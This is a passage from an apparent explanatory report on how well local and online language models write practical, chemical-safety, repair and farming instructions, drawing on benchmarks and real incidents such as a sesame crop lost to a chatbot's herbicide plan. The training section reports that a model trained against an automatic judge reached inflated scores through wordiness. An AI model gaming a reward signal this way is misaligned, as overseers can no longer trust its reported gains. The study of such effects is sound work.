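which corresponds to a success rate of 0.12/1.12, or about 11%. The same calculation for GPT-5 starts at 68% and ends a little under half. In the other direction, taking three steps away from the original task would raise Qwen3 8B from 35% to about 57%, close to its score on StepBench. This assumes that the ratio also holds for procedures shorter than any in How2Bench, so it is only a rough check on the explanation for the gap between the tests.

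The decline is consistent with errors accumulating from step to step, but procedures with more steps also tend to be harder in other ways, which may explain part of it.

Rahmani and colleagues tested order separately by giving each model all the correct steps of a procedure, shuffled, and asking for the original order. GPT-5.6-sol, the best model, restored it for 63% of procedures, compared with 49% for Qwen3 32B, 47% for Gemma 3 27B and 40% for Qwen3 8B. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell from 87% on procedures with two steps, where a guess would be right half the time, to 33% on those with nine or more.

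This result looks worse than it is, because only an exact match to the original order counts. A person fixing a tap can fetch the bucket and the wrench in either order, but an answer that reversed the original order would score zero. GPT-5.6-sol's answers for long procedures were mostly close to the original order. The test doesn't distinguish harmless swaps from dangerous ones, such as taking the tap apart before turning off the water.

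Models that are good at ordering steps also tend to write valid plans. Across the 14 configurations in StepBench, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is an exception that matters because the survival model SurviveV3 is based on it. It restored the order only 16% of the time, yet it wrote valid plans about as often as Qwen3 8B. Someone who half remembers a procedure may get a worse result by asking such a model to put the steps in order than by asking for the whole procedure.

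Small models were also poor at filling gaps. In another StepBench task, the model must pick a procedure's missing step from four options. Every model with 14B parameters or fewer scored between 23% and 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma 3 27B scored 47% and GPT-5.6-sol scored 74%. The task is hard because some wrong options are very similar to the right one. Even so, asking a phone model whether you have forgotten anything looks like a weak safeguard.

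### What a critical failure looks like

Chang and colleagues found failed procedures with required actions missing, times or quantities left out, wrong values, unsafe or impossible actions, and steps that contradicted each other. Their example of a missing action comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large online model, which was asked how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. In the original procedure, the seller notifies the co-owners and then waits 30 days in case one of them wants to buy. Gemini wrote five sensible steps about notaries, letters and receipts, but went from the notice to the signing without the wait. A reader who didn't already know about the waiting period would see nothing odd in the answer.

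Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 passed the same task, although both mentioned a "statutory" period without saying that it was 30 days. The judge's decision is defensible, because the seller at least learns that there is a period to look up. But a procedure can then count as valid without containing its critical value. By the same standard, a plan for treating water with bleach can be valid if it says "add the recommended amount" without giving the dose.

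The judge is also inconsistent about this. On a laboratory procedure for copying DNA, it failed Gemini for writing that the machine should run an "optimized" program without giving temperatures or times, but it passed Claude, which had written "appropriate cycling conditions". Neither phrase seems more usable than the other.

### Tidy and wordy answers

A neat numbered list is poor evidence that the procedure works. Chang and colleagues tracked OLMo 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, throughout its training. About 5% of the way through the initial training on text, it already wrote the requested number of steps nearly 98% of the time and almost never repeated a step, but only 13% of its procedures were valid. By the end of all its training, the formatting had barely changed and 42% were valid. The format is easier to learn than the content because every tutorial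 page has it, whatever the page is about.

Longer answers can also seem better than they are. In early experiments, Chang and colleagues rewrote procedures in more words while trying not to add information, and the scores could go up. Even with strict limits on length, an answer 10% longer relative to the original had about 10% to 20% higher odds of passing. Some of the extra words may have been useful details, such as a temperature. But the rewriting experiments suggest that part of the advantage comes from the judge's bias toward longer answers, and human readers could easily have the same bias.

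### What extra training does

The same team also trained small models to write better procedures, using 100,000 procedures that were not in the test and the judge's verdict as the reward. Qwen3 4B went from 30% to 44%, Qwen3 8B from 39% to 49% and OLMo 3 7B from 27% to 38%. With GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the gains were 7 to 11 points, so the models had not merely adapted to the judge they trained with. The trained 8B model scored slightly above the ordinary Qwen3 32B, though it had its reasoning step switched on.

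The reward also included a term for keeping answers close to the original length. In a trial run without that term, Qwen3 8B reached 67%, almost the same as GPT-5, with answers about 50% longer than the originals. Chang and colleagues regard most of that gain as an artefact of wordiness, which seems right. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a developer reports a huge improvement on a test with an automatic judge and doesn't mention answer length.

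Training models only to imitate the web procedures lowered the scores of those that already followed instructions. Qwen3 8B lost 3 points and OLMo 3 7B lost 8. Their answers also got shorter, which may account for some of the loss.

This matters for specialized downloads like the survival models. "Extra training on survival material" could describe either kind of training, and the two kinds had opposite effects here. Without an accuracy score for SurviveV3 or gpt-oss-surviveV1, there is no particular reason to prefer either to the ordinary model it is based on.

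### Newer procedures and missing kinds of task

The wikiHow articles may have been in a model's training data, which would inflate its score on them. To check for this, Rahmani and colleagues collected 214 procedures from articles created in 2026, after the release of every model in the test except possibly GPT-5.6-sol. Adjusted for category and length, the share of valid plans fell by 16 points on average, and by 13 for Gemma 3 27B, 19 for Qwen3 8B and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B.

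Rahmani and colleagues do not claim that memorization is the cause, although it is the obvious explanation. The new task titles are shorter, averaging about 7 words compared with 11, so the models had less information about what to do. The team also selected and edited the new procedures slightly differently. Scores on the multiple-choice tasks hardly changed.

The How2Bench paper reports an experiment that is also evidence against memorization. Near the end of a 7B model's initial training, the experiment repeated certain web pages up to ten times, until the model could predict their text almost perfectly. Its score on procedures from those pages rose from 14% to 17% at most. For a 32B model, the score rose from 33% to 39%. Near-perfect recall of a page added only 3 to 6 points, so it probably can't explain a drop of 16.

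The cause may not matter much to a user. People typing on a phone tend to ask short questions, and their situation rarely matches an old wikiHow article exactly, so the lower figures are probably closer to what they will get. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would mean roughly one valid plan in three.

Results also vary by subject, and repairs score poorly in both tests. On How2Bench, Qwen3 8B with its reasoning step on scored 60% on education and jobs and 42% on food, but only 31% on home and hobbies and 27% on both electronics and transport. In StepBench, the average over all configurations, including the online models, was 69% for food and entertaining, 65% for garden pests and weeds, 62% for home and garden, and 52% for cars and other vehicles. Neither test is much use for judging farming instructions. How2Bench has no farming topic and puts pages from *Beef* magazine under "industrial".

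How2Bench also leaves out any procedure that depends on a particular brand or product, because a judge can't assess it without knowing the product. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but it excludes a large share of the questions for which people need exact instructions, such as how to replace the belt on a certain washing machine or mix a certain weedkiller. Small models often invent details about obscure products, so their failure rate on such questions is likely to be higher than these scores suggest. StepBench kept some tasks of this kind, but the example it gives is blurring the background in the video app Zoom, where a mistake does no harm.

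More fundamentally, neither team carried out the generated procedures. A judge that only compares texts can detect a missing step, but it can't tell whether the glue holds or the water is safe. The edited wikiHow steps average only seven words, so many probably contain no quantities. If the original gives no dose, the judge may well miss a wrong dose in the answer.

### Newer models and the open-weight gap

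The local models in both tests date from 2024 and 2025. Neither test includes Gemma 4, PrismML's compressed Bonsai 27B or the large models that Edge0 runs on phones and laptops. These newer models are probably better at writing procedures, but Li's results on rare facts suggest that they have improved more at ordering steps and staying consistent than at giving correct doses.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up its score on a general index of model ability and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

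Other estimates of the gap are similar but somewhat longer. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. A plausible reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. Both of the how-to tests draw on public web pages, so they could make open-weight models look a little better than they are.

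None of these numbers is for a model that runs on a phone or laptop. The claim that open-weight models are three months behind is true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which almost nobody can run at home. The how-to scores are a better guide to the gap local users face. Qwen3 32B, which needs a good workstation, scored 22 points lower than GPT-5 on How2Bench, even though it came out only a few months earlier. Qwen3 8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, scored 33 points lower than GPT-5.

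### One good answer is not enough

Both how-to tests score a single answer to each question. A user who trusts a model after a single successful try has even less evidence that it is reliable.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much a single try can overstate a model's reliability. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

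Much of that drop is simple arithmetic, since four independent tries at 97% each will all be right only about 89% of the time. The result is useful because it shows how much less consistent weaker models are. For each of the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues compared the share of families in which at least one of four tries was right with the share in which all four were. The difference was about 8 points for the most reliable model and 80 points for the least reliable.

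These were leading companies' top models and their faster, cheaper versions, and the questions weren't about practical tasks. Still, a small local model is unlikely to be more consistent. If it gives the right dose of bleach when asked about "disinfecting water", it may give a different one when asked about "making flood water drinkable". Averages hide this inconsistency. For StepBench, Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash once with its most likely output and once with some randomness. The shares of valid plans were almost the same, at 84.5% and 83.0%, but the same procedures didn't necessarily fail both times.

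Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A person who uses a model to read a photographed bottle label should therefore check the reading, or type in the strength printed on the label instead.

### What to take from this when choosing

For written instructions, a sensible default is the largest recent model that runs at 4 bits on the device. On a phone, that usually means about 4B parameters, although heavily compressed larger models now fit too and may prove better. On a laptop with memory to spare, a 12B to 14B model is worth the extra space over an 8B. A workstation can run a model of around 30B, and Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B performed similarly.

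If the model has a reasoning step, it's probably worth turning on, but it added only about 3 points for Qwen3 8B on How2Bench and 2 points for Qwen3 32B on StepBench. A user with a slow phone might reasonably decide that this doesn't justify the extra wait and battery use.

General benchmark scores are a weak basis for choosing between two models of similar size, because none of the popular benchmarks tests how well a model writes practical instructions. A score on How2Bench or StepBench is a better guide if it comes from the exact version of the model being considered. Differences of a few points deserve little weight, because the judge's verdicts differ from people's in nearly one case in five.

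When two methods would both do the job, it also helps to ask for the one with fewer steps, because the model has fewer chances to make a mistake and the user has less to check.

Anyone who downloads a model for emergencies can test it beforehand on ten short procedures they know well, such as changing a tyre or cooking rice. Based on StepBench results, the later Qwen3 4B should get about six right and the original about one, so the test would very likely reveal a bad version or a damaged file. It won't reliably distinguish a model that gets 55% of procedures right, which should score five or six, from one that gets 74% right, which should score seven or eight and would still fail on about one procedure in four.

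## Chemistry and repair questions: what tests and accidents show

A wrong answer about chemistry or repairs can injure someone, so these topics need more specific evidence than general how-to scores. One test of chemical safety advice included models small enough to run on a phone. How2Bench's results by topic give some indication of how well models handle repair questions.

### Safety advice for chemical spills

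When a hazardous chemical leaks, American firefighters look it up in the Emergency Response Guidebook, a printed manual of about 400 pages. It covers fire, health effects, evacuation, protective clothing, spills and first aid. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether six language models could give the same advice without access to reference material. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the two smallest models would fit on a high-end phone, and one more would fit on a laptop.

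In the main part of the test, the models gave advice on 100 chemicals, with separate questions for each of the guidebook's six topics. GPT-4 Turbo, an online model, compared every answer with the guidebook. Fully correct answers earned 1 point, partly correct answers earned half a point, and wrong answers earned nothing. Another part had 865 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes about hazardous materials.

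| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Safety advice | Quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 1.9 GB | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| ChemLLM 7B | 3.5 GB | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 7 GB | 25.2% | 60.0% |
| Med42 70B | 35 GB | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35 GB | 50.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | online | 52.7% | 63.9% |

No model was reliable enough to use alone. GPT-4o's score of 52.7% could mean that almost every answer was partly correct, or that about half were perfect and the rest wrong. Phi-3, the smallest model, was only 10 points behind, a much narrower gap between small and large models than on How2Bench. These models are now old, and online services offer far better ones than GPT-4o.

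Phi-4 did better in the quizzes than both smaller models, but its advice scored by far the lowest. Its average was 25.2%, so at least about half of its answers must have scored zero. Yet Phi-4 scored 79.9 on an automatic measure of how closely the wording matched the guidebook, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 80.2. Its answers evidently sounded like official guidance, which is a good reason not to judge safety advice by its tone.

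The questions identified each chemical by a formula, a systematic name or a structural code. Someone who asks about "ammonia" might therefore get better advice than these scores suggest.

### Missing and inflated numbers

Most importantly for practical instructions, the models gave a number of the right kind in only 20% of cases where the guidebook's advice included one, such as an evacuation distance or a waiting time. The missing numbers are often critical. An answer that tells people to move "a safe distance" away isn't exactly wrong, but it leaves out the distance they would have needed to look up.

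When the models did give numbers, these were often much too high. Surana and colleagues measured the relative error, which is the difference between the model's number and the guidebook's, divided by the guidebook's. For an ammonia leak with a recommended distance of 330 feet, an answer of 990 feet has a relative error of

(990 − 330)/330 = 2.

The average error was 2.0 for GPT-4o, 2.8 for Phi-4, 3.8 for Phi-3 and 120 for ChemLLM. An error of 120 would turn 330 feet into about seven and a half miles. A few very large errors can produce an average that high, so ChemLLM's typical error was probably smaller.

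This measure has a serious weakness because the relative error of an answer that is too low can never exceed 1. An answer of 33 feet has a relative error of only 0.9, which is better than GPT-4o's average, although it is much more dangerous than an answer of 990 feet. The averages therefore show that the models sometimes overestimated by a lot, but give little information about how often they underestimated.

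Surana and colleagues describe ChemLLM as the most cautious model because it gave such high numbers. That makes some sense for evacuation distances, although clearing a whole town for a small leak has its own dangers. It makes no sense for doses, because a model that tends to give large numbers would err toward too much medicine or pesticide.

### What the models knew

Most such quizzes offer about four options, so a score of 49% is roughly twice what guessing would achieve. The models did best on hazard communication and workplace safety, averaging 75.6%. They did worst on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, averaging 46.5%, though this figure comes from only three quizzes. The gap may arise because general safety rules appear in many training manuals, while facts about a particular substance are rarer.

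The models also had to translate between different names for the same chemical. Phi-4 got 97.2% right when both names were formal, such as a formula and a systematic name, but 48.7% when one was an everyday name or a number from a shipping label. If that gap is real, it's a problem for the public, because someone holding a bottle of a chemical usually knows it by its everyday name.

Both figures are somewhat doubtful. The scoring required an exact match, so a model that answered with another correct everyday name could get no credit. The high score is also hard to explain, because some questions gave a formula and asked for the structure. Several substances can share a formula, so even a very good chemist couldn't reliably answer such questions. The paper's example, C₄H₁₀O, is the formula of both tert-butyl alcohol and ordinary ether.

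Of the models tested, ChemLLM is the most similar to a specialized download like SurviveV3. Its developers trained it on 7 million chemistry questions and answers, yet it came last in the quizzes and in translating formal names. It gave better safety advice than Phi-3 and Phi-4, however. Surana and colleagues suggest that training on one field may make a model lose general knowledge that emergencies also require. They may be right, but they didn't test the model that ChemLLM is based on, so its weaknesses could equally have existed before the chemistry training.

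### Exams for chemists

Other benchmarks test chemistry as students and researchers learn it. ChemBench, one of the best known, has 2,634 questions. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the online model GPT-4o scored 61% on it and o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 64%. The paper takes this small difference as a sign that ChemBench measures reasoning poorly, partly because a model can often answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the other options. The small difference would also be consistent with Li's finding that reasoning adds little when a question depends on stored facts.

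Someone asking how to clear a blocked drain has no list of possible answers to choose from. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) likewise has no multiple-choice questions. Its 203 difficult questions are mostly in organic chemistry, and their answers are not in databases or search engines. The best of ten models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8%, compared with 36.3% for human experts. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

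These questions are much harder than questions about cleaning products, and much of the difficulty comes from reading and writing molecules as strings of text. Hu and colleagues calculated that differences in this skill explained about 82% of the variation in total scores. A model could be very bad at this and still know not to mix bleach with other cleaners.

The same study also asked simpler questions about the properties of substances, which are more relevant. The models that reason before answering got about 90% of these right, and the others about 76%. Hu and colleagues conclude that once a model recognizes a compound, it can usually connect it with the right properties. This is the best chemistry result in any of these tests, but it is based on about 20 questions. None of the ten models would run on a laptop either. The smallest with open weights has 235 billion parameters and would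 need about 118 GB at 4 bits.

A model can also know the properties of a substance and still miss a danger. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that accept pictures, including some from the open-weight Qwen-VL and InternVL families, on laboratory safety. Human experts did better than all of them. Models with good multiple-choice scores did not necessarily behave safely when they had to assess a situation or plan what to do, so an exam score is weak evidence of safety.

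LabSafety Bench, published by Zhou and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, also tests whether models can identify laboratory hazards. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, takes the study's results as a warning that retrieval, which supplies a model with reference material, "isn't a seatbelt". Someone who keeps safety documents beside a local model should therefore read the relevant passage instead of assuming that the model used it properly.

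### Household products and the hazard nobody mentions

Many household accidents involve a danger that the user doesn't mention in their question. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example with a photograph of a chlorine-based disinfectant and an acidic toilet cleaner. The user asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Each label has its own dose, but the user doesn't say whether they want to use one product or both together.

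Mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner releases toxic chlorine gas. A model could read the dose for each product correctly and still write a dangerous plan that combines the two products. In the example, a model using the paper's method asks whether the user intends to mix the products and warns that this could be extremely hazardous. After the user replies that they want only one, the model gives the instructions for that product.

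That answer is better than a refusal or a general request for more information. The example is meant to show the method at its best, so it doesn't indicate how often models ask the right question. An ordinary local model may well not ask at all. Whatever the model answers, the safe practice is to use one cleaning product at a time and rinse the surface well before using another.

*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) describes a larger collection of everyday dangers. The researchers gathered 100,000 questions from real users, had a language model suggest related unsafe actions, such as mixing disinfectant with toilet cleaner, and had people check the suggestions against safety manuals and similar sources. The benchmark pairs questions with pictures so that the text alone doesn't reveal the danger. It also includes harmless versions of some questions. Without these, a model that warned about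 everything would get a perfect score, even though people soon stop reading warnings that come with every answer.

Asking the model directly about dangers may help. *Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Tsyganskiy, 2026) tested eight models, including the online models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on twelve ordinary requests, each with a hidden physical hazard. A model earned credit only if it mentioned the hazard without a hint. If it didn't, Tsyganskiy asked once whether anything could be unsafe and scored that answer too. The results suggest that the models often had the relevant information but left it out of their first answers.

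This was a pilot study in a journal for high-school research, and twelve requests are too few to rank the models. Still, the follow-up question takes almost no time, so it seems worth asking a local model as well. A "no" shouldn't reassure anyone, because small models did poorly at finding missing steps in StepBench.

### The supermarket recipe bot

An early public failure came from the Savey Meal-bot, a recipe planner that the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE offered customers in 2023. Customers entered three or more leftover ingredients and received a recipe. The service ran online on GPT-3.5, according to Business Insider's *A supermarket experimented with AI to generate meal ideas for leftovers* (2023).

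Customers soon began entering household products that aren't food. The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* reports that the bot suggested a recipe that would have produced chlorine gas, as well as "poison bread sandwiches" and mosquito-repellent roast potatoes. These customers were testing the bot, so the episode doesn't show how often it gave dangerous answers to people planning real meals.

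The mistake is still instructive because the answer had the right form. The bot was meant to turn a list of ingredients into a recipe, and it did so even when they weren't edible. A filter that accepted only food would have prevented this. Someone who asks a local model to make a cleaner from whatever is under the sink has no such filter, unless the model itself identifies two of the products as dangerous together.

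### The bromide poisoning

In the best-documented case of harm, a 60-year-old man poisoned himself over three months by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online. He was worried about the effects of salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet, and he made the switch after consulting ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, which draws on the medical report. He arrived at an emergency department hallucinating and claiming that a neighbour was poisoning him.

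The diagnosis was bromism, which results from long exposure to bromide. Doctors in the early 20th century knew the condition well because sodium bromide was then used as a sedative. According to Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*, bromism may have contributed to almost one in ten psychiatric admissions at the time.

Three doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, described the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. They couldn't access the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody has established exactly what he asked, which version of the model answered, or whether the answer included a warning. The heading for the case in AI Incident Database's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) correctly describes ChatGPT as having "reportedly" suggested the substitution.

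The doctors also asked ChatGPT the question themselves, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. Because the chatbot's answers vary from one try to the next, such a test can show only what answer the man might have received.

According to the case report, the man had read that chloride can be swapped with bromide, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It isn't clear whether the chatbot gave this qualification or the doctors added it as an explanation. Either the man overlooked or misunderstood a correct caveat, or the chatbot left out the purpose for which the substitution makes sense. In both cases, the remedy is to state the purpose in the question. "What can replace chloride?" has several reasonable answers, but "What can I eat instead of table salt?" rules out most of them.

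Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson referred the publication to the company's terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosis or treatment and that users should not rely on their output alone. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that, according to the company, its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and to train its products to recommend professional advice. That training seems more useful than the terms of service, which few people read before asking a question.

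Some press coverage overstated the evidence. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) accuses the New York Post of sensationalizing a less dramatic medical article. A single case can't show how often chatbots give dangerous dietary advice, or whether the man would have found the same idea on a website.

The sodium bromide case shows a limit to checking an answer by its result. A repair that fails usually does so within minutes, but the man took the compound for months, and by then his symptoms included paranoia, which probably made it harder for him to suspect his diet. Anything that a person will eat, drink or breathe over a long period needs to be checked before the first use.

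### What a repair answer must get right

Repair instructions depend on the exact product. Manufacturers sometimes change a part without changing the product's name, so two washing machines that look identical may need different pumps. The question should therefore include the full model number, which is usually on a plate or sticker. Even then, a local language model may have no information about that machine and may describe a typical one instead. In a similar case, a model described a well-known software package when Dasu and colleagues asked about an invented one.

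The answer also has to cover stored energy. Unplugging a microwave oven cuts the power, but a capacitor inside can hold a dangerous charge afterwards. A garage door spring remains under tension, and a car on a jack can fall. An answer that starts with "unplug the appliance" looks careful but may still omit the step that prevents an injury, and a beginner is unlikely to notice the omission.

Many critical values in repairs are arbitrary numbers, such as part numbers. A wrong part number usually wastes money and a few days. Torque, the turning force used to tighten a bolt, matters more, and the unit matters as much as the number. If the correct setting is 80 newton-metres and someone sets the wrench to 80 foot-pounds, they apply about 36% too much torque.

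Wiring colours vary by country and by the age of the installation. A black wire is normally live in an American house, but in an older British one it is normally the neutral. Advice that is correct in one country could kill someone in another, so a model's identification of a wire by colour is not enough to make it safe to touch. A suitable voltage tester gives direct evidence of whether the wire is live.

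The order of the steps matters both when taking a machine apart and when putting it back together. A model may describe reassembly as "reverse the steps", which leaves out the torque settings and any seal that needs replacing.

Unlike with a chemical recipe, the user can often see straight away whether a repair worked. But a machine that runs again isn't necessarily safe. If someone replaces a fuse that keeps blowing with one of a higher rating, the appliance may start working because the fuse no longer protects the wiring. Wheel nuts that are too loose may hold for the first few miles.

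### What How2Bench shows about repairs

On How2Bench, a closed-book test, Qwen3 8B scored 15 points lower on electronics than on food. With 500 procedures per topic, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Chang and colleagues compared seven models, ranging from a 7B model to GPT-5. After adjusting for the number of steps, the number of tools and the length of the answers, they found that procedures in electronics and industry were more likely to fail, while those in food and education were more likely to succeed. The pattern was broadly the same for all seven models, which suggests that a larger model makes fewer errors in repairs, but that repairs remain relatively difficult.

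The benchmark's sample procedure for electronics shows what these scores do and don't measure. The task is to maintain a pedestrian turnstile, and the original has ten steps:

- Cut off the power.
- Open the cover.
- Clean the inside.
- Tighten loose screws.
- Lubricate moving parts after checking them for wear.
- Adjust the balance spring after 30,000 operations.
- Replace old or damaged wires in the power circuit.
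- Polish the outside and apply anti-rust oil.
- Paint over scratches.
- Clean the sensor windows.

An answer that put the first step after the second could expose someone to live parts, and a good judge should catch that. However, the original omits the torque for the screws, the type of lubricant, the rating for the replacement wires, and the fact that a spring can store energy after the power is off. A generated answer could leave out all of this, or get some of it wrong, and still match the original well.

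The original may itself contain an error. Paint sticks badly to oily metal, so painting the scratches before applying the oil would make more sense. A model that changed the order would improve the procedure, and the judge would have to recognize the change as an improvement.

Some originals are more specific. A procedure for patterning metal on a lathe, in the home and hobbies category, gives a speed of about 500 revolutions per minute and a cut about 0.016 inches deep. Tasks like this test critical values much better. The industrial example is about waterproofing a basement and includes steps such as arranging site visits by the manufacturer. A model that described the physical work instead might fail for leaving those steps out. Some of the difference between topics could therefore come from the kind of web page behind each task rather than from how hard the work is.

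The judge is also less proven in these fields. Before Chang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of ordinary people, they removed procedures that require specialized knowledge. That was sensible, because an amateur can't tell whether a wiring procedure is correct. But the 80.5% agreement rate therefore applies to easier material, and the judge may be less accurate on electronics. The team warns that the score can't replace expert review or a real trial when safety is at stake.

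Models did slightly better when given a longer list of tools and materials in How2Bench, which may be useful to people with a repair to do. For Qwen3 8B, each extra item went with about 2% higher odds of a valid plan, or about 10% for five more items. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, five more items went with about 35% higher odds, while OLMo 3 7B showed no clear effect.

This is only a correlation, and a list taken from the correct procedure contains part of the answer. A person who hasn't done the job before can't write such a list, but they can name the tools they own, the parts they have bought and whatever is printed on the old part. This at least makes it easier to notice when the model's answer calls for a tool they don't have or describes a part that isn't in the machine.

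## Farming questions: what tests and losses show

Unlike a washing machine, a field has no manufacturer's manual that gives one correct set of instructions. Whether a spray kills the weeds, does nothing or kills the crop depends on details that the model doesn't have access to and the farmer may not mention. Most of the evidence comes from online chatbots, some with web access. Small local models would probably do worse.

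### What the right answer depends on

A herbicide has to kill the weeds and spare the crop, so a product that works well in one crop can destroy another. Its safety also depends on the crop's growth stage and how the farmer applies it. A crop may tolerate a herbicide before the seedlings come up but not afterwards, and some products are safe between the rows but not on the crop's leaves.

Correct farming advice depends on the region because pests, resistant weeds and regulations vary. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that advice on rice pests differs substantially between Bihar in India and western Kenya. Governments register each pesticide for particular crops, and the label lists those crops with the permitted doses. In the United States, it is illegal to use a pesticide in a way that conflicts with its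 label.

This information also goes out of date. Singh and colleagues, who work for the nonprofit Digital Green, estimate that pesticide approvals and resistance change within one to three years. A local model doesn't change until the user downloads a new version, so a two-year-old model may recommend a product that has since lost its approval.

Even an up-to-date model needs information about the farm. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples: what grew on the plot before, how much fertilizer the farmer has already applied, and which supplies the farmer can get and afford. A typical question about spraying could easily leave out five or six important details, compared with one in the bleach question from the power cut.

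### The sesame loss in Chuzhou

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu in Chuzhou, Anhui province, China, asked a chatbot how to deal with the weeds and insects in his sesame. He followed its plan and lost his whole crop of 150 mu (about 25 acres). Lizhi News first reported the loss. The earliest reprint appears to be 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from August 1.

A fuller reprint, 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), describes the chat log. On July 10 the chatbot wrote a "complete" plan for spraying the field from the air. It recommended two herbicides, haloxyfop and fomesafen, and two insecticides, thiamethoxam and emamectin benzoate. The day after spraying, the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

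A local pesticide dealer told the reporter that fomesafen is for broadleaf weeds in soybean fields and must not be sprayed on sesame. An agricultural technician added that farmers can use it in some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but that spraying the whole field will kill the crop. Aerial spraying covers the whole field, so it would have put even those crops at risk.

The plan would have made more sense for soybeans. Haloxyfop kills grasses and fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds, so together they control most weeds in soybeans. But sesame is also a broadleaf plant. Nobody has published the cause of the error, but one guess is that the chatbot gave a common soybean treatment for a rarer crop, much as a model in Dasu and colleagues' study described a popular software package under an invented name.

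The company's customer service told the reporter that the app has no knowledge base of its own and compiles public information from the web. It promised to find out which page had caused the error. This explanation is incomplete, because a language model also has knowledge stored in its parameters and can combine correct pages into a wrong answer.

百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the chatbot as Doubao, an online service from ByteDance. None of the reports suggests that the model ran on Wu's phone, so this was a failure of an online model rather than a local one. But a local model could make the same mistake, and it would have no web pages to check its answer against.

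Wu had used the chatbot for more than a year, asking when to spray and when to fertilize. He was doubtful at first, but the answers seemed good and he came to rely on them completely. A good year is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that one answer in 50 would ruin a crop, and that a farmer asks one question a week. The chance of a year without a ruinous answer is

0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35,

so about a third of such farmers would have a perfect record after a year and every reason to trust the next answer. Many farming errors are also hard to see. If a farmer fertilizes a week too late, the yield may drop a little, and the farmer will probably blame the weather.

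Small print above the conversation warned that AI-generated content may contain errors. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that a sentence of caution in the answer would have prevented the loss. A specific warning, such as "fomesafen kills sesame", almost certainly would have prevented the loss, though a general one might not have.

The chatbot did name fomesafen as the cause when Wu confronted it afterwards. In Tsyganskiy's pilot study, too, models often identified a hazard only when asked about it. But Wu's second question contained a large hint, since the seedlings were already dead. The chatbot might not have named fomesafen if he had asked before spraying whether anything in the plan could harm sesame.

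Wu did not verify the advice, as TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* points out. He could have asked the dealer, who knew that fomesafen was wrong for sesame, or called Anhui's 12316 telephone hotline, where technicians answer questions about pesticides. Hotline staff told reporters that township technicians can also visit a field to inspect the crop. The state broadcaster CCTV used the case to urge people to check AI advice about anything involving living things or safety, a warning that 深圳新闻网 reposted as *农户误信AI建议150亩芝麻全毁* (2026).

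### Weed scientists rate four chatbots

*Battle of the Bots*, from GROW, a network of American weed scientists, is more useful for judging how often chatbots get herbicides wrong, which the sesame loss can't show. Four scientists asked 24 questions of the kind farmers bring them every week, including some with several parts and a few with spelling mistakes. They rated each answer excellent (3 points), good (2), fair (1) or poor (0).

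Three of the systems were the general chatbots ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google Gemini. The fourth, ExtensionBot, is a nonprofit service that aims to use only material from Cooperative Extension, the network through which American state universities advise farmers. Overall scores ranged from 51% to 60%, with ChatGPT highest and ExtensionBot at 54%.

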